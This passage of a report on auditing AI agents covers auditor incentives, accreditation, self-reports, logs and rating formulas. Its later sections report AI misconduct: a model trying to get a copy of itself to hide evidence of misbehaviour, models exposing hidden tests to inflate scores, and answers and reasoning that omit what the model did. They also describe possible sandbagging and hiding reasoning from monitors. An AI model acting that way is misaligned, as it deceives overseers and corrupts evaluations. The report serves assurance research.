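Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them.

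Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also expect the parts to depend on each other. For example, without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

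The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Most safety properties also have no agreed measurement. Still, the incentive is the same wherever a developer picks its auditor and can pick another one next year. Rotation and certification didn't keep the auditors in Gujarat honest, so the disclosure rules and cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues suggest for the lower assurance levels may not be enough either while the company still chooses and pays the auditor. They want the industry to move away from payment by the audited company, perhaps towards insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best.

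Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy. Suppose a laboratory reports results for sixty attacks on the refund agent. A second laboratory could pick twelve at random and rerun them on the same release. If the first laboratory had invented ten of the sixty results, the sample would include at least one of them about 91% of the time. The rerun would expose an invented result only if the agent behaved differently from the report, but the first laboratory couldn't count on going undetected.

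### Who checks the checkers?

An assessor's accreditation is itself an attestation, and it may rest on little evidence. The US Department of Defense (DoD) lets some contractors score their own cybersecurity but requires an authorised outside firm to assess those with more critical information. A non-profit called the Cyber AB authorises these firms once they meet twelve requirements. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examines how this process worked for 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023.

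The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the 11 firms, and hadn't verified the quality lead's certification at four. It hadn't adequately verified that any of the firms had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. When a firm reported having such a person on staff, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. An address can still exist after the person has left the job, and it doesn't show what the person does.

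The inspectors also watched the department's own assessors examine three firms that wanted authorisation. The inspectors disagreed with one conclusion about each of two firms, and wrote that both would have failed if the assessors had applied the requirement properly. One of the two had no set period after which it disabled unused accounts. The assessors accepted this because the firm had only two employees.

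These samples weren't statistical, so the results don't give a failure rate for all assessors. The inspectors also didn't show that the 11 firms were incompetent or had certified insecure contractors. But the department had no quality-assurance process that would have detected either problem. It planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies, which would have added another attestation. A shop owner should ask who confirmed an AI auditor's qualifications, and how.

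### Practice up to December 2026

Leading AI companies are starting to promise outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House, formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would adopt internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls are effective (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the auditors' reports.

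The White House published the accord's first dates on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same day, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

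A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on the last day of the year. The auditor may also start a month before the standards it is supposed to check the company against are in place, and the company will set those standards itself. Until reports describe the audit's scope, access and findings, "has an external auditor" is evidence only that the company hired one.

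The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) summarises the laws on third-party audits that Illinois, California and Virginia have passed. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on this legislation, so it isn't neutral. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring developers of leading models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results. California's SB 813 provides for working groups to set standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a state commission to study how to license auditors.

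A legal duty makes it harder to skip an audit, but the audits in Gujarat were compulsory too. Who selects the auditor, who pays the auditor and who repeats the work will matter at least as much as the duty.

An accurate audit does little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh et al., 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 211 were adverse and pointed to a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 that met the paper's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings,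 but only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems, because a company may fix a fault quietly or announce the fix without mentioning who found it. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers addressed problems that the British and American government institutes had found before a model's release. But a customer can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so if a laboratory finds that the refund agent pays out when a customer splits a claim, the shop needs the finding, the change the developer made and the result of a new test.

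### Objections to outside audits, and the replies

The lowest assurance level could cost more than a small developer earns from its refund agent. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation should lower the price, and that the level should depend on the stakes. A narrower job also costs less. An engineer might need only a few days to read one payment service's code and live settings, and could settle more about requirement 6 than months of conversations with the agent would. But a very low price should worry the buyer, as it did in Gujarat, because it may not cover the checks.

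Giving evaluators deep access can expose a developer's trade secrets, customer data and the model itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides, since evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that a developer could train on. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use its monitored computers or split the sensitive material between teams. Companies already accept similar arrangements when a possible buyer inspects their books. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, to match types of access with their security risks and ways to reduce them. Software that hides each side's secrets from the other is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

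Secrecy is a good reason to control how auditors see sensitive material, but a weaker reason to withhold it entirely. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of leading models. They suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from security firms, universities and accounting firms. These specialists would help with familiar work, such as checking who can create approval records, but would help less with judging whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

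The Pentagon's programme shows how hard it is to expand assessment capacity quickly. By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting. The department still hadn't documented what it would do if they couldn't meet demand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that it recommended planning for such outside factors and that the department agreed. Authorising more firms would ease the shortage, but the inspector general's findings show the risk of doing so without checking whether they qualify.

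*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators aren't independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from those companies. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anyone acts, a short or badly funded test helps the developer.

The way evaluators get their access and money gives some support to the complaint about independence, although governments and philanthropists fund some of them. The burden of proof depends on how people use the results. An assessor can keep the burden on the developer by requiring evidence for each claim and recording the claim as undetermined when the evidence is missing. Requirement 6 would still be undetermined after the laboratory's letter, and the developer would still have to let someone read the code.

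## Using what developers and AI systems report about themselves

Fifteen of the refund agent's twenty requirements rest on the developer's own reports, and the laboratory's letter didn't change that for any of them. The assessor still has reason to question the developer rather than mark all fifteen as undetermined and stop there, because some of the facts exist only inside the company, and even an unreliable answer can show where to look for them.

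### What a self-report can tell an assessor

The assessor could talk to the refund agent at length without learning which employees can create approval records or whether a former engineer's password still works. The developer has to supply that information, at least at first. Companies that train models know many more facts like these, such as whether anyone deliberately suppressed an ability that an outside evaluator is trying to measure.

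A report deserves more trust when it hurts whoever makes it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told it about several incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent this. METR took the disclosure as a good sign about the company's monitoring, but would worry if a later model showed far fewer such problems, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

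An admission of a problem is credible, but it doesn't show that there are no others. A developer that reports three incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports none. A self-report can therefore show that a requirement isn't met, but not that it is. For example, if the refund agent's developer reports that two unapproved refunds of $300 went out from the live shop in October, that is enough to fail requirement 19. A report that there were none would leave the requirement undetermined.

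Self-reports also take little effort to collect. A developer can answer twenty questions in an afternoon, and the answers help the assessor decide where to focus testing. If the developer answers "yes" for the payment check but "partly" for gift cards and store credit, the assessor should start by trying to get a gift card.

### The case for letting developers assess themselves

Defenders of self-assessment argue that developers know the most about their systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious risks. One answer is to let developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them.

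Practical arguments also favor in-house review. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that in-house reviewers expose less sensitive information to outsiders and can have deeper, more continuous access than most external assessors. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a six-month outside audit could easily finish after the model it examined has been replaced.

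These are good reasons to have the developer do much of the work, but weaker reasons to accept its results unchecked, because someone who knows a system well also knows which facts make it look good. As their title suggests, Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors don't propose relying on trust alone. We would need to measure how much unchecked self-assessment raises ratings.

### Using a report without relying on it

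For requirement 12, the assessor can treat the developer's release policy as a lead and ask for the list of changes with their test results.

Records are usually better evidence than a company's summary of its staff's opinions. Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of its model and cited the results in a risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

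If the developer has too many records to check, the assessor can draw a random sample. Suppose the developer made 40 changes between September and November, and the assessor picks ten. If engineers skipped the tests for four of the 40, the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If they skipped the tests for only one, the chance is 25%. Since a single untested change means the developer fails requirement 12, a clean sample of ten can't establish that the developer meets it. With only 40 changes, the assessor should check them all.

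The assessor, not the developer, has to choose the sample, and the developer's list of versions has to be complete. An engineer who forgot to test an urgent fix may also have forgotten to list it. The assessor can compare the list with a source the developer doesn't control, such as the hosting company's record of when new versions went live. If a version appears in that record but not on the list, the assessor has reason to doubt the rest of the list.

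Some statements will remain unchecked. Financial auditors ask managers to put such statements in a signed letter, known as a written representation. The international standard on these letters, ISA 580, treats them as necessary evidence, but not as sufficient on their own for the matters they cover. An assessor can record one for the refund agent like this:

> Requirement 7. On 4 December 2026, the developer's head of engineering stated in writing that the live shop has the same approval settings as the test copy. She said she had compared the two configurations herself that day. The assessor has not seen the live configuration. Evidence: self-reported. Result: undetermined.

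The letter names a person who can't later claim to have been misunderstood, and people tend to check things before signing, though the letter by itself doesn't make the statement more likely to be accurate. Her explanation of how she knew also matters, because "To the best of our knowledge, the settings match" would be true even if nobody had looked.

### The assurances behind one evaluator's conclusion

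Independent evaluations can also depend on a developer's written statements. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and concluded that it was a low-risk improvement on earlier models with respect to the dangers of AI greatly speeding up AI research and of AI systems surviving on their own outside human control. This conclusion relied on METR's own tests and on five assumptions that the tests couldn't establish. METR lists OpenAI's statements in support of each assumption and makes clear that it took them as true without verifying them.

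| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI stated | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't make the test results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and nothing in training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records and interviews with the staff who ran the training |
| The model isn't suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its abilities fit the increase in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor | Compute records, and trials of the monitoring on planted cases |
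| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts them, and METR received every method known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's internal test results |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight covers security-critical functions | Access permissions and activity logs |
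| METR's upper limit for near-future models is reasonable | Confidential information | Readers can't tell, because the statement isn't public |

The statement about sabotage describes current practice at OpenAI, so an auditor with access could check it much as they would check the refund agent's permissions. Several of the other statements are about what OpenAI knows. OpenAI could report "no known evidence" after an exhaustive search or without searching at all, so a reader would need to know who looked and where.

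The assumptions also affect METR's own observations, because METR depended on OpenAI's word to interpret records it had examined itself. METR thought the model hadn't deliberately underperformed partly because the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it. That is much weaker evidence if training had taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning.

Still, asking was better than silently assuming the same things. METR had introduced this "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of GPT-5, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. If an answer is later found to be false, readers can also see which part of the conclusion to reconsider.

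A developer can give a wrong answer in good faith, and a questionnaire with no follow-up may leave it uncorrected. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar checklist, which Anthropic completed for its Claude Opus 4 models. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

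METR also tried to check the answers against what staff believed. It asked Anthropic to show the answers to employees, who could then notice any false ones, and sought interviews with employees who hadn't yet seen them. It had completed only one of these interviews when it published the review. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer's account is weak evidence about a whole company. The method is still sound, and the refund assessor could copy it by asking two engineers separately how urgent fixes reach the live shop.

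The companies also decide how much an evaluator can publish. METR collected non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report discloses that any of the four could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

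METR takes no payment for these exercises, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to their models. It also acknowledges that it needs good relations with those companies to get information at all. This is an admission against interest, and it gives readers a reason not to take a missing criticism as a sign that nothing was wrong.

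### What recent reviews of disclosure found

Several projects collect and compare what AI companies disclose. They are useful for finding which questions developers leave unanswered, but most of their material comes from the companies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular information. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had rewritten many indicators and added new companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed before. Most companies publish evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate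 the model, so a reader can't tell whether a high test score partly reflects questions the model had already seen.

Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that did so and six for which the researchers compiled the report. The three highest scorers all wrote their own reports, while the three lowest all had theirs compiled by the researchers. Open companies may be more willing to write a report, and a company that writes one can also earn points for information that nobody else could find. These effects can't be separated using the scores. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

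Developers disclose even less about agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight pieces of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. According to the index's website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

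Agents that businesses use to automate their work had the worst coverage, with 66% of safety entries empty. The refund agent is most similar to this group. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tried to break into its Breeze system but gives no methods or results, so a shop owner learns little more than that a test took place.

Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" where they confirmed that something doesn't exist. An assessor should read the 25 agents without published safety results as "none found", since their developers may have tested them and kept the results private. The researchers didn't test any agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents.

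The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, not just their disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and awarded grades from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute warns that it can't independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

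Five of the nine companies answered the institute's 35-question survey, and they took the top five places in the index. This is partly because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than the quality of a safeguard. But the index also uses evidence from outside the companies, such as investigative journalism and safety benchmarks run by outside researchers.

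| Index | What comes from the companies | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Reports written by seven companies; public documents of the other six | The researchers' searches and scoring |
| AI Agent Index | Public documents, demonstrations and corrections | The researchers' annotations, but no tests |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and five survey responses | Outside benchmarks, news reports and seven expert graders |

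### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to report some information and punishes some false statements. According to Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors, the law lets companies design and carry out their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

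This gives a disclosure under SB 53 somewhat more weight than a blog post, since a deliberate lie could have legal consequences. But the exception would probably cover an honest mistake like Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. The power to verify a disclosure also doesn't mean that anyone has verified it. According to the Carnegie report, California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

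SB 53 wouldn't apply to the refund agent's developer, because it builds on another company's model. The company that trained the model may have to file disclosures, but those wouldn't cover whether refunds above $200 need approval.

The EU's AI Act lets providers declare their own compliance for many of the systems it classifies as high-risk. For most of the sensitive uses on its list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which ISO/IEC would call a first-party attestation, and no outside body has to take part. By signing, the provider takes legal responsibility for the claim, and it must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. Some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval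 follow stricter procedures.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who receives a declaration should check which date applies to the system and whether the provider signed the declaration before it was required. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't on the high-risk list, so its developer could comply with the Act without making such a declaration.

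### Internal audit

A company can also check its own reports before outsiders see them. An internal audit function examines whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work. It reports directly to the board, so the engineers who built the refund agent would have no authority over the person checking their answers. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that leading AI developers get this kind of assurance about the whole organisation. Existing checks mostly cover particular models or security certificates.

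Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it, and how the company makes decisions. Audits of a model give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and the rules on who can stop a release change slowest. So internal audit would suit requirements 12 to 18, which cover the refund developer's testing, reviews and incident records. An internal auditor could compare every change with its test results without sending the code outside the company.

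The eighth commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for providing assurance to the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risks adequately. The company can use its own staff, an outside firm or both. Gomez and colleagues favour using both, led by an internal chief audit executive, because employees can handle the most sensitive material while outside specialists add expertise and credibility.

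Internal auditors work for the company, so their findings are still self-reported evidence to outsiders, but good auditing can make a self-report much better. An outside assessor should ask whether the auditor reports to the board or to the head of engineering, and whether managers can edit the findings. The assessor should ask for the auditor's working papers as well as the conclusion. Anthropic did something similar when it gave METR an unredacted draft of a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. A review that records disagreements inside the company is more informative than one that approves everything because, like an admission, it goes against the company's interest.

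### What the AI system reports about itself

Assessors need to treat an AI system's account of its own conduct separately from a developer's report, because no person vouches for it. They can learn how often the system's statements are accurate only by comparing them with what it did.

Experiments suggest that what an AI system reports can differ greatly from what it did. In Hoang's chess experiment, none of the Astra model's first 20 final answers disclosed that it had used a chess program. If the attempts were independent, the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as 14%, but a user who relied on those answers would have been wrong about how the model played every game. The instructions were vague, so using the program might be excusable, but the answers were still incomplete because they didn't mention it.

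METR faced the same problem on a larger scale when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. A submitted solution is in effect a claim to have done the task, but the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, or used its submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

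Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer in the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

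METR says a model's reasoning might not reveal a bad motive because the thought may be simple enough that the model doesn't need to write it down, or because training may have discouraged the model from writing it. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks that take many steps. Skipping an approval takes very little planning, so finding no bad motive in the refund agent's reasoning would be weak evidence that it meant to follow the rule.

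Incriminating reasoning is much more useful. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. If the refund agent writes "the customer seems angry, so I'll skip the approval", the assessor has a very good reason to check that payment. Here too, a self-report can point to a failure more easily than rule one out. The assessor also needs to know whether it is reading the original reasoning or a summary, which is a question on METR's checklist.

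The refund agent's statements are easy to test because the assessor controls the payment account and the approval records in the test copy. Suppose the agent writes "manager approval obtained" in 120 of the 300 customer files, but only 114 of those have a matching approval. The payment service may have stopped the other six payments, so requirement 2 could still pass. But the assessor has observed evidence that the agent sometimes records approvals that never happened, so nobody should use its notes to settle requirement 19.

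### Signed logs and secure hardware

Developers can make their records harder to alter, for example by having agents sign their web requests cryptographically. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent did this. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature would help a shop establish which agent asked for a refund, but not whether the customer deserved one.

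A log can protect a whole series of events by storing a hash of the previous entry with each new one. If the developer deletes a $900 refund from the middle, the later hashes no longer match. The developer could still rebuild the log from that point onwards, so it should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. Any later version of the log then has to match the deposited hashes. The hashes protect entries only after the software has written them. If a refund was never logged, the chain has no gap, and the assessor would still need the payment processor's list to find it.

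Secure hardware extends the protection from the record to the program that produced it. Some processors can run software in an isolated area that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or change. The processor then signs a statement containing a hash of that software. This statement is an attestation only in the cryptographic sense. With suitable software, it could link hashes of the model, the test cases and the results, so that the developer couldn't secretly test one model and sell another. An outside assessor could verify this without seeing the model, which partly addresses concerns about trade secrets.

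The assessor would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the guarantee covers only what runs inside the isolated area. If the refund agent runs there but the payment service runs elsewhere, the signed statement can show which payments the agent requested but not which were sent. The signature also doesn't show whether the tests were any good. Twenty polite requests for $50 refunds could produce a perfect score with a valid signature, and only someone who read the test cases would notice that none came near the $200 limit.

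## Turning graded evidence into a maturity rating

The assessor has graded the evidence about the refund agent and now needs a single rating. Suppose the scheme rates each of the twenty requirements from 0 to 5. In the test runs, the agent behaved well with ordinary customers and badly with determined ones, so the assessor rates the five requirements it observed at 2. The developer rates itself 5 on the other fifteen. The plain average is 4.25, close to the top of the scale, even though the assessor gave a 2 to every requirement it observed.

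Rating schemes have four ways to make the developer's word count for less:

- A weight makes an item count less in the average.
- A credit multiplies the item's rating down but leaves its full place in the average.
- A cap stops a rating from passing a given level unless there is stronger evidence.
- A gate is a requirement that the agent must meet to reach a level, whatever its total score.

The table applies them to the refund agent and three variations on it. The weight and the credit are both 0.4, and the cap is 2. The gate holds an agent at 2 unless all five behaviour requirements reach at least 3 in observed runs.

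| Rule | Refund agent: 5 observed at 2, 15 claimed at 5 | Better agent: 5 observed at 4, 15 claimed at 5 | Candid developer: 5 observed at 2, 15 claimed at 1 | Untested agent: 20 claimed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.25 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Weight on claims | 3.64 | 4.55 | 1.45 | 5.00 |
| Credit on claims | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Cap on claims | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
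| Plain average with a gate | 2.00 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Observed requirements only | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | No rating |

### Why weights discount so little

The weight and the credit are the same number, but they give the refund agent 3.64 and 2.00. The sums differ only below the line:

Weight: (5 × 2 + 15 × 0.4 × 5) / (5 + 15 × 0.4) = 40 / 11 = 3.64

Credit: (5 × 2 + 15 × 0.4 × 5) / 20 = 40 / 20 = 2.00

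A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, so an item with a low weight also adds less to the denominator. The fifteen claims still make up 6 of the 11 units of weight, or 55%. To bring the refund agent's rating down to 2.5, the assessor would have to cut the weight of each claim from 0.4 to about 0.07.

If every item is self-reported, the weights cancel. Twenty claims of 5 give (20 × 0.4 × 5) / (20 × 0.4) = 5.00, and any other weight above zero would give the same result. A scheme that uses only weights can therefore give an untested agent full marks. It also penalizes testing, because the refund agent scored 5.00 before anyone tested it and 3.64 afterwards. A developer could raise the score again by persuading the people who run the scheme to add questions that only developers can answer. With a hundred self-reported scores of 5 instead of fifteen, the refund agent would score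 4.67.

Credits avoid this problem because an untested claim of 5 counts as 2, so testing helps the developer whenever the assessor observes more than a 2. The refund agent's observed ratings happen to be exactly 2, so the credit gives the same result as the observed requirements alone, but the two rules give different results for the better agent.

Credits also discount admissions of low maturity, as the candid developer's column shows. This developer admits to a rating of 1 on fifteen requirements, and the credit reduces each rating to 0.4. There's no reason for this discount, because an admission is the most believable kind of self-report. Weights also make the admissions count for less, but this raises the developer's overall rating from 1.25 to 1.45. The cap works best here because it cuts a claim of 5 to 2 and leaves an admitted 1 unchanged.

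Leaving out the claims is simple and hard to game with words, but it hides how little the assessor checked. The refund agent's 2.00 is based on only five of the twenty requirements. If the other fifteen could each score anywhere from 0 to 5, the true average lies between 0.50 and 4.25. The plain average of 4.25 is therefore the best case the observations allow, which makes it a poor choice for the reported result.

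### Which form does the Agent Maturity Compass use?

The Agent Maturity Compass landing page and README both give self-reports a weight of 0.4, but neither gives the formula that turns weighted evidence into a level. The landing page says that self-reported claims "cannot dominate your score", and the README calls them "capped, can't inflate score". Those descriptions would fit a credit or a cap, but not a weighted average, in which the refund agent's fifteen claims hold more than half the weight.

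A sample result on the landing page shows scores of 3.8, 4.1, 3.4, 3.5 and 2.3 on the five dimensions, and 3.5 overall. The plain average is 3.42, which rounds to 3.4, but weighting each dimension by its number of questions gives 3.45, which rounds to 3.5. The Compass may well average its dimensions this way, but the sample doesn't show how it treats a self-reported answer within a dimension.

The Compass also has "evidence-gated level caps", which stop a score from exceeding what the evidence supports. Its improvement path requires evidence coverage of at least 20%, then 50%, then 80%, and from the 50% step onwards the gateway must have observed the evidence. If coverage means the share of questions with observed evidence, the refund agent has 25% and would not get past the 20% step. If the underlying formula were a weighted average, caps like these would fix most of the problems it causes.

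Anyone with the tool can find out which formula it uses by answering every question with the highest self-reported rating, supplying no other evidence, and reading the score before any caps apply. A weighted average would return the maximum score, while a formula that treats the 0.4 as a credit would return 40% of the maximum. A buyer who receives a Compass score should ask for this test result, or for the formula, before relying on the 0.4.

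### The AgentStripes formula

AgentStripes combines credits with gates, and Naik and colleagues publish the whole calculation. Each capability has a rating from 0 to 3 (absent, basic, adequate or strong) and an evidence credit from 0 to 1:

capability score = (rating / 3) × evidence credit

The total is an average of these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Capabilities count three times, twice or once, according to how much harm a weakness could cause:

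total = 100 × sum of (severity × capability score) / sum of severities

The severities appear above and below the line, but the evidence credit appears only above it, so it can't cancel. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven. The final level is the lowest of the stripes earned and the limits that three gates set:

- The basics gate holds an agent at 0 stripes if its purpose, instructions for running it, tool descriptions or protection of secrets rate below 1.
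- The safety gate holds it at 1 stripe if any of up to six safety capabilities rates below 2. One of them is that consequential actions wait for approval or are otherwise constrained.
- The demonstration gate depends on the weakest evidence for the safety behaviours. It holds an agent at 2 stripes if nobody has shown them in runs, at 4 if only the developer has, and at 6 if the evidence is a published suite or the assessor's own tests. Seven stripes take independent testing.

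In a worked example, an invented agent has ten capabilities, one of them unassessed. Its total is 51.25 if that capability is left out, which would earn four stripes, or 48.24 if it is counted as 0, which would earn three. But nobody has run this agent, so the demonstration gate limits it to two stripes in both cases.

Multiplying the rating by the credit has an awkward result, which the authors acknowledge. A strong mechanism that exists only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. An adequate mechanism that an assessor can see in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. The developer who wrote an impressive description is slightly ahead of the one who built something. As an alternative, Naik and colleagues tried reading the credit as a ceiling, so that a capability earns the lower of its rating and its credit:

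| Mechanism | Rating / 3 | Credit | Multiplied | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, documented only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adequate, documented only | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Adequate, shown in code | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Adequate, shown in the assessor's tests | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ceiling ranks the built mechanism above the described one. But it gives the developer of an adequate mechanism no reason to have it tested, since reading the code already earns 0.67. Neither version is clearly right, but the choice has limited effect because the gates usually decide the level. Varying the credits and severities at random changed at most one of the 30 final levels.

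The refund agent shows why the gates are needed. Suppose the assessor applies the formula to its twenty requirements, dividing ratings by 5 instead of 3 and treating all requirements as equally severe. Each observed requirement scores 2/5 × 1.00 = 0.40, and each claimed one scores 5/5 × 0.50 = 0.50, so the requirements that nobody checked score higher than those the assessor tested. The total is 47.5, enough for three stripes. A safety gate at two-thirds of the maximum rating, as in AgentStripes, limits the agent to one stripe because its handling of approvals reached only two-fifths of the maximum.

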